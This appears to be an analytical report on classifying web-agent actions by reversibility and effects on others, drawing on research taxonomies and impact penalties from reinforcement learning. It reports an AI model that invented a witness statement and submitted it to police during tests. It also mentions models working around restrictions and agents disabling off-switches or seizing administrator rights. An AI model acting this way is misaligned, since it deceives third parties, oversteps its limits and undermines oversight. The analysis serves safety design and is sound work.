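The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second, third and fourth are hard to dispute. A tenant can't agree on the landlord's behalf to receive a complaint. The first premise is doubtful.

People send messages and post reviews without asking those affected. A diner doesn't need the chef's permission to write that the soup was cold, and a job applicant may write to a manager who never asked to hear from them. If people needed consent for every effect that matters, most correspondence and nearly all criticism would be wrong. The first premise is therefore false as stated.

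A weaker premise is still defensible: an action that affects someone needs either their consent or to be the kind of action people generally accept from one another. For example, restaurants that serve the public accept reviews, and a company that publishes an email address accepts mail. People don't accept some other actions, such as posting a friend's medical records, however often they occur. The original argument applies in full to these actions, so the user's approval doesn't replace the friend's consent.

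Even accepted practices depend on assumptions about the sender. Readers assume that a reviewer ate at the restaurant, and a restaurant that answers enquiries assumes that the person asking might come. An agent can break these assumptions with the user's full approval. If a user tells an agent to "ask around for a table on Friday" and it writes to 60 restaurants, at least 59 will be answering someone who won't eat there. Each message is ordinary and polite, but the effort of writing by hand would stop most people from sending 60.

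Approval is still useful, because a user who reads a draft review, checks it against the meal and agrees to post it takes responsibility for it and gives the restaurant someone to answer. This is much closer to vouching for the review than to consenting on the chef's behalf. But if the agent invented the complaint about cold soup and the user clicked "Approve" without reading it, nobody has vouched for the review. A classification should therefore keep marking an action as affecting third parties even after the user approves it.

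### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself, rather than a customer, had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases.

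Anthropic had barred the model from signing in anywhere, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The ban on destructive submissions comes closest to covering the tip, but a false statement deletes nothing and leaves the website working. It could harm the people who read it and anyone they come to suspect.

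In the form, the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", named the street given on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the killer, so the tip would have given investigators nobody to look for, but a claimed sighting on a named street could still have drawn attention to people who live there.

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic had found it in the logs of its own tests on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

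| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Even a month-long undo window would have closed long before anyone knew there was something to undo.

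Very little was undone, and the tip was still in the website's records, marked as spam, when the police looked in October. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't run and couldn't have counted on had kept it from being forwarded to anyone at the department. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, notes that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. The filter thus prevented the worst burden, detectives following a false lead. If the tip had got through, they could have spent up to 81 days on it before a retraction reached them.

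The burden on the police came afterwards, when they had to search the tip records and issue a statement. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that officials met with Anthropic's representatives. The police statement stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". If the victim's relatives read that a machine had invented a witness, correcting the website's records would not undo the effect on them.

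Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers a wider set of incidents in four categories. The tip fits the category of sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have. The other three categories concern a software flaw and restrictions on access to data or tools. Fortune describes a second incident with forms, in which a model submitted them to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission, which was the committing step.

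Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The tip looks like a different failure, because the instructions allowed forms and the model had no restriction to get around. It gave itself a task that only a real witness could honestly complete, and made up the witness. An agent that respected every access restriction could still do this.

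Anthropic says that the incidents it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". This fairly describes the outcome of the tip but understates the risk, because the outcome depended on a spam filter. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It is also changing its training, and it has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". These measures may prevent another false tip or help find one sooner. Asking for the user's approval would not have stopped this one, because the test was automated and had no user.

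## Classifying actions from reading to deleting

Most of what a web agent does on a website falls into eight kinds of action: reading, drafting without submitting, changing private settings, purchasing, posting, messaging, changing access rights and deleting. Each kind includes both harmless and seriously harmful actions, so this order doesn't rank them by severity, and a rule that lets the agent act freely up to some point in the list won't work.

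"Undoing" an action still means restoring the site's records, and here it also means restoring the user's money. This definition keeps reversibility separate from effects on other people. For example, a review that its author can delete counts as easy to undo, and what readers learned from it counts as an effect on them.

### Reading and drafting

Reading normally has no committing step. Opening or scrolling through a page changes nothing the user would want to undo, so no undo window applies, and nobody else notices the visit unless the site sends read receipts. The visit leaves only an entry in the site's log and the information now in the agent's context. Zhai and colleagues distinguish this context, which the agent's operator can always cut back, from the state of the world, which may be impossible to restore. For example, cutting back the context removes a confidential figure from the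 agent's memory, but not from a public form where the agent has already posted it.

A link that acts as soon as it opens is an exception to the rule. When an agent follows "Confirm your email address", the site may change the account without any further click. WebOperator, Dihan and colleagues' agent, would probably miss such a link both before and after clicking it. It treats links as typically safe before a click, and afterwards it takes a GET request from the browser, the kind that fetches a page, as a sign that nothing changed.

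A draft isn't final until the agent presses "Submit" or "Send". Until then, the user or the agent can clear the text, usually leaving no trace except perhaps a saved draft. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues label ticking a box to acknowledge the privacy terms in a US passport application as safe, even though the application as a whole is a serious legal matter.

Shared documents are the exception because they have no submit button. The editor saves each word as the agent types it and shows it to any colleague who has the document open. The agent can delete the words, but they stay in the editing history. If the agent writes a blunt sentence about a colleague and then softens it, the colleague may already have seen the blunt version.

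### Private settings

The step that makes a changed setting take effect depends on the page. A switch often works at once, while changes to a form full of menus usually take effect only after the agent clicks "Save". The user can reverse the change alone, generally for as long as the account exists, if somebody knows the old value. Afterwards, an automatic security email may be almost the only trace, and nobody else needs to know.

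Noticing that there is something to undo can be harder than undoing it. A participant in workshops run by Zhang and colleagues had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. She didn't notice straight away, and the small change had a lasting effect on her learning. Changing the level back takes seconds, but it doesn't recover the time spent on lessons at the wrong level. An agent should therefore tell the user when it changes a setting, even if it didn't need permission.

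A user who switches a profile from private to public can switch it back without anyone's help, but strangers can read years of old posts in the meantime. The setting may be in the same menu as the display language, so an agent that classifies actions by menu would misclassify it.

### Purchases

An agent usually commits to a purchase by clicking a button such as "Place order" or "Pay now", often a page or two after "Checkout". The user can ask to cancel, but the seller has to agree and return the money. The purchase is harder to undo once the parcel ships and can't be undone after the return period ends. Even if it is undone, the user may lose the postage or pay a cancellation fee. The purchase also affects the seller, who invited it, and any other shopper who wanted the item if it was the last one.

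Returnable goods can give the user a long time to undo an agent's mistake. In the essay *the price tag is the wrong number*, TinyFish, which sells web-agent technology, gives the example of a $2,000 television from Costco. If the agent picks the wrong model, the user has 90 days to notice and return it.

A gift card purchase can be hard to undo, because whoever has the code can spend it and shops often refuse returns. Returning a $2,000 television can therefore be easier than returning a $20 gift card.

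### Posts and messages

A post takes effect when the agent clicks "Post" or "Publish", and a message when it clicks "Send". Both reach other people, but the author keeps more control over a post because it stays on a site where the author can usually delete it at any time without anyone's help. An email goes to the recipient's mailbox, which the sender can't access. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message within a time limit, two minutes in an example from Zhang and colleagues, after which the sender can only send another message.

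In both cases, readers still remember what they read, and any notifications, screenshots and quotations in replies remain. The people affected include anyone the text describes, who may never see it.

Some sites hold new reviews for a moderator, so clicking "Post" doesn't publish the review immediately, and the user may be able to withdraw it before any customer reads it. Among messages, a reminder sent to the user's own address is the exception, because nobody else receives it and the user can delete both the sent and received copies.

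### Access rights

A change of access usually takes effect when the agent clicks "Share", "Remove" or "Save" in a sharing menu, and the site often emails the other person at once. The owner can reverse the change in seconds, at any time. If the agent gave someone access, reversing it helps only until that person opens the files, since they can then read or copy them. If the agent removed access, the harm grows the longer the person is locked out. For example, restoring access the next morning doesn't help a colleague who couldn't open a grant application on the day it was due.

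Withdrawing access to a shared folder does not remove downloaded copies or the invitation email. A change in access affects the person who gains or loses it, and possibly everyone else whose work is in the folder. Cancelling an invitation that nobody has accepted has milder effects, because the recipient has not seen the files and is left only with an email and a link that no longer works.

### Deletion

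Deletion often happens in two stages. First, the item moves to a recycle bin, from which the user can restore it without help. Gmail, for example, keeps deleted mail for 30 days. The item is then removed from the bin when the user chooses "Delete forever" or "Empty bin", or when the retention period ends. After that, it can be recovered only from a backup. Restoring a private file from the bin usually undoes the deletion completely, and nobody else needs to know that it was gone.

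Deleting a calendar event with guests is an exception to the rule. Even if the event goes to a bin, the site may email a cancellation to everyone invited. Restoring the event can send more emails, and by then some guests may have made other plans.

### The eight actions on two axes

The following table places the usual case of each action in bold. The other entries are exceptions.

| | Affects only the user | Affects someone else |
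|---|---|---|
| Leaves nothing to undo, or lapses on its own | **Reading a public page**; **drafting in a private form** | Choosing a time on a restaurant site, which holds a table for ten minutes |
| The user can undo it alone | **Changing the display language**; **moving a private file to the recycle bin** | **Posting a review**; **giving a colleague access to a folder**; making a profile public |
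| Undoing it needs someone else's help or costs money | Deleting one's own account, if customer service can restore it | **Buying goods that the shop takes back**; handing ownership of a folder to a colleague |
| Nobody can undo it | Emptying the recycle bin when there is no backup | **Sending an email**, once any sending delay is over; permanently deleting a shared project |

Deletion appears in three of the four rows, so an agent learns very little from the word "delete". Restoring a file from the recycle bin is easier than returning a television, which is easier than unsending an email. A scale from reading to deleting would rank deleting the file highest, even though it is the easiest of the three to undo.

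Sorting individual cases instead of kinds solves only part of the problem, because some cases are still hard to rank against each other. Each case can be described by two numbers (u, t), where u is its row, from 0 to 3, and t is 1 if it affects someone else and 0 if it doesn't. One case is clearly worse than another if neither of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. Sending an email (3, 1) is therefore worse than moving a file to the recycle bin (1, 0). But this rule can't rank posting a review (1, 1) against emptying the bin (3, 0), because each has one higher number.

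A single ranking of actions has to rate either posting a public review or emptying the bin as riskier, and the right order depends on whose agent it is. Emptying the bin is riskier for a student whose only copy of a thesis is in the account, while a company that has to answer for its employees' public statements has more to fear from the review.

Sorting actions by price doesn't help either. TinyFish contrasts the television purchase with an email that costs nothing to send but reveals a client's credit status to an outsider. A spending limit would block the purchase but allow the email.

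A product may still need a single label, because at each step the agent either pauses or goes ahead. It could use the stricter of the two labels for that decision, as long as the system keeps both. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting what a bank's AI agents may do and how well anyone has checked it, takes a similar approach. It grades the evidence about an agent on four axes and uses the lowest grade as the headline, but keeps all four visible. After a web agent makes a mistake, the separate labels could help the user decide whether to try restoring a deleted file or apologize to someone affected.

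### What the expert workshops changed

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Washington, settled on many more than two properties. They asked 12 experts, all from one large technology company, to imagine a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and to name the actions they would want to confirm first. The experts then criticised the researchers' draft list of categories.

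The workshops added effects on other users and made the reversibility options more detailed. The draft had three options: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. The final version adds one for actions that can be undone only before a deadline, such as sending a message that can be retracted within two minutes, and one for actions that become harder to undo in stages, such as placing an order that is harder to cancel once it ships. A separate category, "Roll Back Effects", records whether undoing an action returns everything to its initial state, leaves the original change visible, or causes something new, such as a confirmation email.

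Other changes concern what an agent can know. "Execution Verification" records whether the screen shows that an action worked. In the paper's example, someone turns off a garden watering system from a phone, the command fails, and they find out from the water bill. "Statefulness" covers effects that depend on outside conditions, such as a bank login from abroad that triggers extra security checks. The researchers also replaced the frequency of an action with idempotency, which is whether repeating the action has further effects. This is more useful for an agent that retries after an error, since pressing "Send" twice may cause harm that pressing "Save" twice would not.

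The result has 10 general categories and, by the paper's count, 35 specific ones. The general categories are:

- the user's intent
- effects on the interface, on the user and on other users
- reversibility and roll-back effects
- idempotency and statefulness
- execution verification
- the scope of the impact, which may be immediate, lasting or in the future

To collect examples to label, the researchers then asked 15 people to explore phone apps from a list of 97, using test accounts, and to record actions they would not be comfortable leaving to an AI agent. A team of 16 trained annotators labelled the 250 resulting recordings, with two people on each and a third to settle disagreements. They set aside 41 as incomplete, which left 209.

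The annotators also rated each action's overall impact. "Minimal" meant they would let an agent do it without asking, "moderate" meant they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and "significant" meant they would rather do it themselves. They rated 26.8% of the actions minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant.

AndroidControl and MoTIF are two older collections of phone tasks. Only 7.8% of sampled actions in AndroidControl and 1.9% in MoTIF were moderate or higher, because most of the tasks were browsing and searching. An agent could do well on either collection without facing a serious action.

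### Why people disagree about reversibility

The first two annotators often chose different labels, and reversibility was among the worst categories.

| Category | Options | Agreement between the first two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Statefulness | 3 | 98.1% |
| Idempotency | 3 | 95.8% |
| Overall impact level | 3 | 95.0% |
| Roll-back effects | 3 | 90.5% |
| Impact on other users | 3, more than one allowed | 77.9% |
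| Impact on the user | 4, more than one allowed | 69.4% |
| Impact on the interface | 5, more than one allowed | 62.3% |
| Reversibility | 5 | 55.5% |
| User's intent | 5, more than one allowed | 51.6% |

These are raw percentages, which can flatter a category if one label is much more common than the others. *AStockArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that make investment decisions, has a clear example. Two annotators gave the same label to 1,221 of 1,293 items, or 94.4%, but nearly all the labels were "coherent". Two people who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed 89.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

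κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, kappa is (0.944 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891), or about 0.49, a much weaker result than the raw agreement of 94.4%.

The same correction can be estimated for the phone study. If both annotators had used the five reversibility options equally often, they would have agreed by chance 20% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. If both favoured the same option, kappa is lower. For the overall impact level, the shares of the three labels among the 209 recordings imply a chance agreement of about 37% and a kappa of about 0.92. The paper doesn't make clear whether its percentages also cover the older collections, where most actions were minimal. If they do, kappa is still about 0.8, so one common label doesn't fully explain the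 strong agreement on impact level.

The reversibility options overlap, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Cancelling an order can take several steps, have a deadline and get harder after shipping, so it fits three of the five options. The paper gives account deletion as an example of two options. It counts as reversible in several steps if the owner can restore the account by proving their identity, but as irreversible without outside help if customer service has to restore it.

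The annotators also lacked evidence about whether an action could be undone. They worked from recordings, and a recording of someone deleting an account rarely shows how to get the account back. That information is on a help page or in the site's terms. Zheng and colleagues let their annotators carry out an action on the real website when its risk was unclear, and revise the label after seeing the result.

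Other studies suggest that people can agree well about agents' actions if the question is narrow and the evidence is on the screen. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators judged whether each step of a computer-using agent served the user's task. They could see the task, the earlier steps and the screen after the action, and they reached a kappa of 0.84. They disagreed mainly about how severe a harm was.

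In contrast, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) had three annotators mark where someone should have intervened in the same 56 agent actions. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but all three never flagged the same action. One pair agreed less often than expected by chance. The 95.0% agreement on impact level may therefore not carry over to decisions about when to interrupt an agent mid-task. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that annotators who agreed on an action's categories sometimes disagreed on whether its impact was moderate or significant.

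A more precise specification may not be enough either. When Sufi reviewed the draft ratings for the R0 to R4 scale with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched them. This suggests that the written rules left room for interpretation, although it doesn't measure independent agreement.

In any scheme of this kind, low agreement makes one person's reversibility label weak evidence. A model that copied the first annotator perfectly would match the second only 55.5% of the time, so a low score may be partly due to inconsistent labels. It would be better to ask questions that someone can check, such as whether the account has a recycle bin, when it empties, and who has to approve a refund. Two people reading the same help page should give the same answers. If nobody can find the answer, the label should be "unknown", and the agent should treat the action as hard to undo.

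Disagreement about whether an action can be undone matters less for deciding when an agent should pause. Two people can disagree about whether customer service could restore a deleted account and still agree that they want to delete their own accounts themselves. The disagreement matters more after a mistake, when somebody has to know how to undo the action.

### Four schemes side by side

The R0 to R4 scale of Waghmare and Sufi comes with a suggested policy for each class:

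- **R0, no effect:** the agent acts freely.
- **R1, restorable:** the agent acts, then tells the user.
- **R2, compensable:** the agent asks, or stays within a budget approved in advance.
- **R3, hard to recover:** the agent asks every time. Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- **R4, irreversible:** the agent never acts on its own, though the user may explicitly authorise the action.

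The next table applies four schemes to one typical case of each action. Where a scheme gives the case as an example, the table uses the scheme's own label. The other entries follow from the schemes' definitions.

| Action | Zhang and colleagues: reversibility and impact on others | Zheng and colleagues | Dihan and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a public page | Instantly reversible; none | SAFE | Safe | R0 |
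| Typing a review without posting it | Instantly reversible; none | SAFE | Safe | R0 |
| Changing the display language | Instantly reversible; none | LOW | Destructive | R1 |
| Ordering returnable goods | Depends on the stage; no category fits | HIGH | Destructive | R2 |
| Posting a public review | Several steps; shares content | HIGH | Destructive | R4 |
| Emailing a client | Irreversible without outside help; shares content | HIGH | Destructive | R4 |
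| Giving a colleague access to a folder | Several steps; shares content | HIGH | Destructive | R3 |
| Moving a private file to the recycle bin | Several steps; none | LOW | Destructive | R1 |

Only Dihan and colleagues give the same label, "destructive", to changing a setting, moving an item to the recycle bin and sending an email. They do this because any change to stored data can make WebOperator's record of earlier pages unreliable. After a destructive action, the agent discards all earlier states and starts a new search from the current page. The label therefore reflects an action's effect on the agent's search and is little guide to the harm it causes.

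The check that WebOperator makes before each click also never flags an action if the user isn't signed in. The model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police had instructions from Anthropic not to sign in anywhere, so this check would have let the tip through. WebOperator's later check of network requests would probably have detected the submission, but only after the tip was sent.

**Purchases.** An order for returnable goods is R2 because the buyer can get the money back at a cost known in advance. The amount doesn't matter, so a $20 book and a $2,000 television are in the same class. Zheng and colleagues count financial risk towards the HIGH tier even if a refund is likely. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for letting users roll back an agent's work across several apps, classes a completed financial settlement as irreversible. An order can still be R2 if its payment is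 irreversible, because a refund compensates the buyer through a new payment and leaves the original on the record.

The phone taxonomy has a different problem with purchases. Its categories for effects on other users cover their content, their data and what they think of the user, so none fits a shopper who missed the last item or a shop that packed a parcel needlessly. So a scheme can include other people and still omit some of the ways an action affects them.

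Waghmare and Sufi put posts and messages in R4 because the content reaches outsiders. The two-axis table records that as an effect on other people, separately from reversibility, so it lists a review as something its author can undo alone.

*Task-State Governance* disagrees more deeply, classing an erroneous notification as something the sender can compensate for by sending a cancellation. Which label is right depends on the content. A prompt correction repairs nearly all the damage from an email that gives the wrong time for a meeting, but none of the damage from one that discloses a client's credit status. Any single label for "sending an email" is therefore too strict for the first case or too lenient for the second.

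**Access rights.** The scale puts all access changes in R3, the class for actions that are hard to recover from, even though a folder's owner can withdraw a colleague's access in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi list this among the scale's limitations, since R3 also contains actions that can't be reversed without another person's help. The R3 label alone therefore doesn't show whether a change is easy to reverse. Asking every time before granting new access is still a sensible policy, because the colleague may open the files before anyone notices a mistake.

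Half of the eight actions are in the HIGH tier, although they range from R2 to R4, because the tier combines irreversibility with effects on others and financial risk. The tiers also leave a gap. LOW covers only actions that affect the user alone, while HIGH requires significant or irreversible consequences. A "like" on a stranger's photo fits neither definition, because it affects someone else but is trivial and the user can undo it.

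**Irreversible actions.** The strictest reversibility option in the phone taxonomy is for actions that nobody can undo "without external intervention", such as losing an account that customer service can restore. The taxonomy has no option for actions that nobody can undo even with help. An email that its recipient has read and a deleted file with no backup would get the same label as the restorable account, so a user who trusted the label might try to reverse something irreversible.

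## Side-effect penalties and what they say about web actions

Waghmare and Sufi count relative reachability, a measure from reinforcement learning, among the precedents for their five classes. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can under a rule its designer wrote. The rule nearly always leaves something out. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path, because the rule doesn't mention vases.

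Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups therefore worked on impact penalties, which lower an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

total reward = r − β × d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, and b is the baseline state. The function d measures how much s differs from b, and β sets the weight of this penalty. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, but the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Walking through the vase saves only a few steps, so with a suitable β the agent does better to go around it.

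### Relative reachability

The simplest choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x, in a world where actions have predictable results, as

R(x; y) = γ^N

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y. The discount γ is at most 1, and with γ = 0.9 each extra step takes off 10%. If no route exists, R is 0. The "unreachability" penalty is then 1 − R(s; b).

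This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, so after the first vase the agent has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability fixes this by asking how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only by a longer route:

d(s; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

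Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither push allows an exact return to the start, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. On a scale where the safe path scores 1 and the corner path scores 0, agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 and agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

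### One email in four places

The same calculation works for an email that is in the inbox, in the archive, in the trash or purged. Moving it between the inbox and the archive takes one step each way, and so does moving it between the inbox and the trash. The agent can purge it only from the trash, and can't bring it back afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| The email is now in | Inbox | Archive | Trash | Purged | Average loss against the inbox |
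|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.07 |
| Trash | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Purged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

Archiving reduces the reachability of the inbox by 0.1, the trash by 0.09 and the purged state by 0.081. The archive becomes easier to reach, which counts as no loss. These losses total 0.271, or about 0.07 when averaged over the four states. Purging reduces the reachability of the inbox by 1 and of the archive and trash by 0.9 each, for an average of 0.70. The penalty for purging is therefore about ten times the penalty for archiving, although the formula has no explicit rule against purging.

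Moving the email to the trash gets a slightly smaller penalty than archiving it, because "purged" is on the list of states and the trash is one step away from it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps one learned from people's feedback. If the user never wants to purge anything, "purged" gets a weight of zero, and archiving and trashing get the same penalty, 0.063.

When the discount γ is 1, the penalty is zero for archiving and trashing and 0.75 for purging. The discount determines whether the penalty covers only irreversible changes or also the effort of reversing the others.

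### Attainable utility and future tasks

Being able to reach a state is a narrow idea of what people want to protect. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced it with the ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, and called the method attainable utility preservation:

penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best, with later rewards discounted. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, nothing) so that the units of reward don't matter. They then multiply the result by a weight λ and subtract it from the task reward.

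The designer doesn't know the correct reward, but an action that interferes with many goals probably interferes with the correct one too. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every plan that needs a clean floor. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one gridworld.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. It would also miss a web agent that grants itself administrator rights or connects the user's calendar without being asked, since that agent gains abilities and loses none.

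In the mailbox, giving the agent one goal per location and averaging as before raises the penalty for archiving from 0.07 to 0.09 and for purging from 0.70 to 0.75. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages changes that people want.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase can't hold flowers. They turn the penalty into a bonus for being able to complete a future task:

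bonus(s) = β × D × sum over tasks i of F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i. In the experiments, each task is to reach one particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. V_i(s) is again γ^N, where N is the number of steps to task i's goal. D is 1 when the current task ends. Before that, it is 1 − γ, to reflect the chance that the task ends at that step.

Without β and D, the bonus is 0.90 if the email is in the inbox and 0.25 if it is purged. But this bonus alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. When a person eats a meal, every future task that involves the food becomes impossible, so the agent gets a larger bonus if it takes the plate away first.

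To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that does nothing, and give credit for a future task only up to what that agent could have achieved. In the mailbox, the reference agent leaves the email where it is. The bonus for the inbox stays at 0.9025, while the bonus for a purged email falls to 0.2025, because the reference agent would need two steps to purge it. The difference, 0.70, equals the relative reachability penalty. They show that the two methods always give the same incentives when actions have predictable results. The 2020 paper therefore justifies the earlier formula more than it introduces a new measure.

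### A sent message and what its reader knows

All these measures depend on what the modelled state includes. Suppose an agent emails a price to a client by mistake and then deletes the copy in the Sent folder. If the model covers only the mailbox, deleting the copy restores the original state, so the penalty returns to 0 and the mistake looks fully undone.

If the state also includes whether the client has read the price, and the client reads it at once, there are three possible states: no copy and an unaware client, a copy and an informed client, and no copy and an informed client. The agent can move between the last two by deleting and resending the email, but it can never return to the first. Sending the email therefore makes one of the three states unreachable, a penalty of 0.33, and deleting the copy doesn't reduce it.

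In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study side effects that change what others know or believe. They extended an existing method to avoid some of these effects in certain cases, and they regard the rest as an important open challenge. These effects are hard for a web agent to assess because what a client knows doesn't appear on any page.

Even the corrected model misplaces the harm. The 0.33 measures an option the agent has lost, that of returning to a world in which the client doesn't know. Emailing a birthday greeting would lose the same option and get the same score. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which designs an agent around the care of others, similarly objects that future tasks and attainable utility protect the agent's own futures.

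### Counting other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to the reward. During the task, the agent receives α₁ × r, its own reward times a weight. On finishing in state s, it also receives

γ × α₂ × sum over V of P(V) × V(s)

Each V is a guess at how well someone else can do from state s onwards, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" are α₁ and α₂. With α₂ = 0 the agent is selfish, and a larger α₂ makes it give up more of its own reward for others.

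Suppose a web agent gets 10 points for deleting all the old videos in a shared folder and 6 for deleting only the user's own. There is a 20% chance that a colleague still needs the others and would lose 50 points if they were deleted. With γ and α₁ at 1, deleting everything scores 10 − 10α₂, so the agent deletes only the user's videos if α₂ is above 0.4. The paper also describes a version that uses the worst case instead of the average. Deleting everything then scores 10 − 50α₂, so the agent makes the same choice if α₂ is above 0.08.

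In one experiment, two agents shared a gridworld. Each had to build a box in a locked factory, and there was only one key.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent was selfish, it left with the key. Returning the key would have lowered its score by 1 point and raised the other agent's by 90, so it started returning the key once α₂, the weight it gave the other agent's score, passed 1/90, or about 0.011. A very small weight was therefore enough to prevent most of the damage. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the other go first, which only moved 8 points from the first agent to the other.

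Giving more weight to one person can also hurt someone else. In another example, an agent can reach an exit by walking through a neighbour's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the neighbour, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer way too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that is closer to harm avoidance, because it doesn't reward the agent for making others better off than they were at the start.

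The paper acknowledges three limitations. It assumes that the agent already has a realistic set of guesses about other people's prospects, and doesn't explain how to get one. Different people's rewards may be on very different scales. An agent that expects a deduction on finishing may also have a reason never to finish. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen et al., 2022) applies the idea to planning and defines negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

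### Baselines and offsetting

A penalty also needs a baseline to compare the current state with. Researchers have used three, and each can encourage a different kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | The state used for comparison | What a web agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Remove a colleague's editing rights to stop them deleting a shared file |
| Inaction | The world now if the agent had never acted | Cancel an order that the user wanted |
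| Stepwise inaction | The world now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Let a free trial turn into a paid subscription |

An agent whose baseline is the starting state is penalized for every change, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect in 2018 with a sushi restaurant environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt. Agents with either of the other baselines left it there, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. New mail and colleagues' edits to files are routine on the web, so an agent with a starting-state baseline would have many changes to interfere with.

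The inaction baseline causes offsetting, in which the agent completes the task and then undoes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a winter coat. The agent earns 50 points for placing the order and loses 2 points for every step at which the world differs from one without the order. If 15 steps remain, the agent loses 30 points by leaving the order in place but only 2 by cancelling it after one step, and it keeps the 50 either way. In the corresponding gridworld, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt to break.

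The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. The order adds a 2-point penalty, and cancelling it would not reduce that penalty. But the effects of each action then become part of the baseline. If the agent starts a 14-day free trial to download one report, the baseline includes the subscription from the next step on, so the first payment counts as no change.

Researchers deal with such delays by letting both worlds run on, with the agent doing nothing in either, and comparing them along the way. This also puts a number on an undo window. If the trash never empties, moving an email there costs 0.05, as before. If it empties itself after 30 steps, the cost is about 0.07, and after three steps it is about 0.52. (These figures use the same discount of 0.9 for waiting.)

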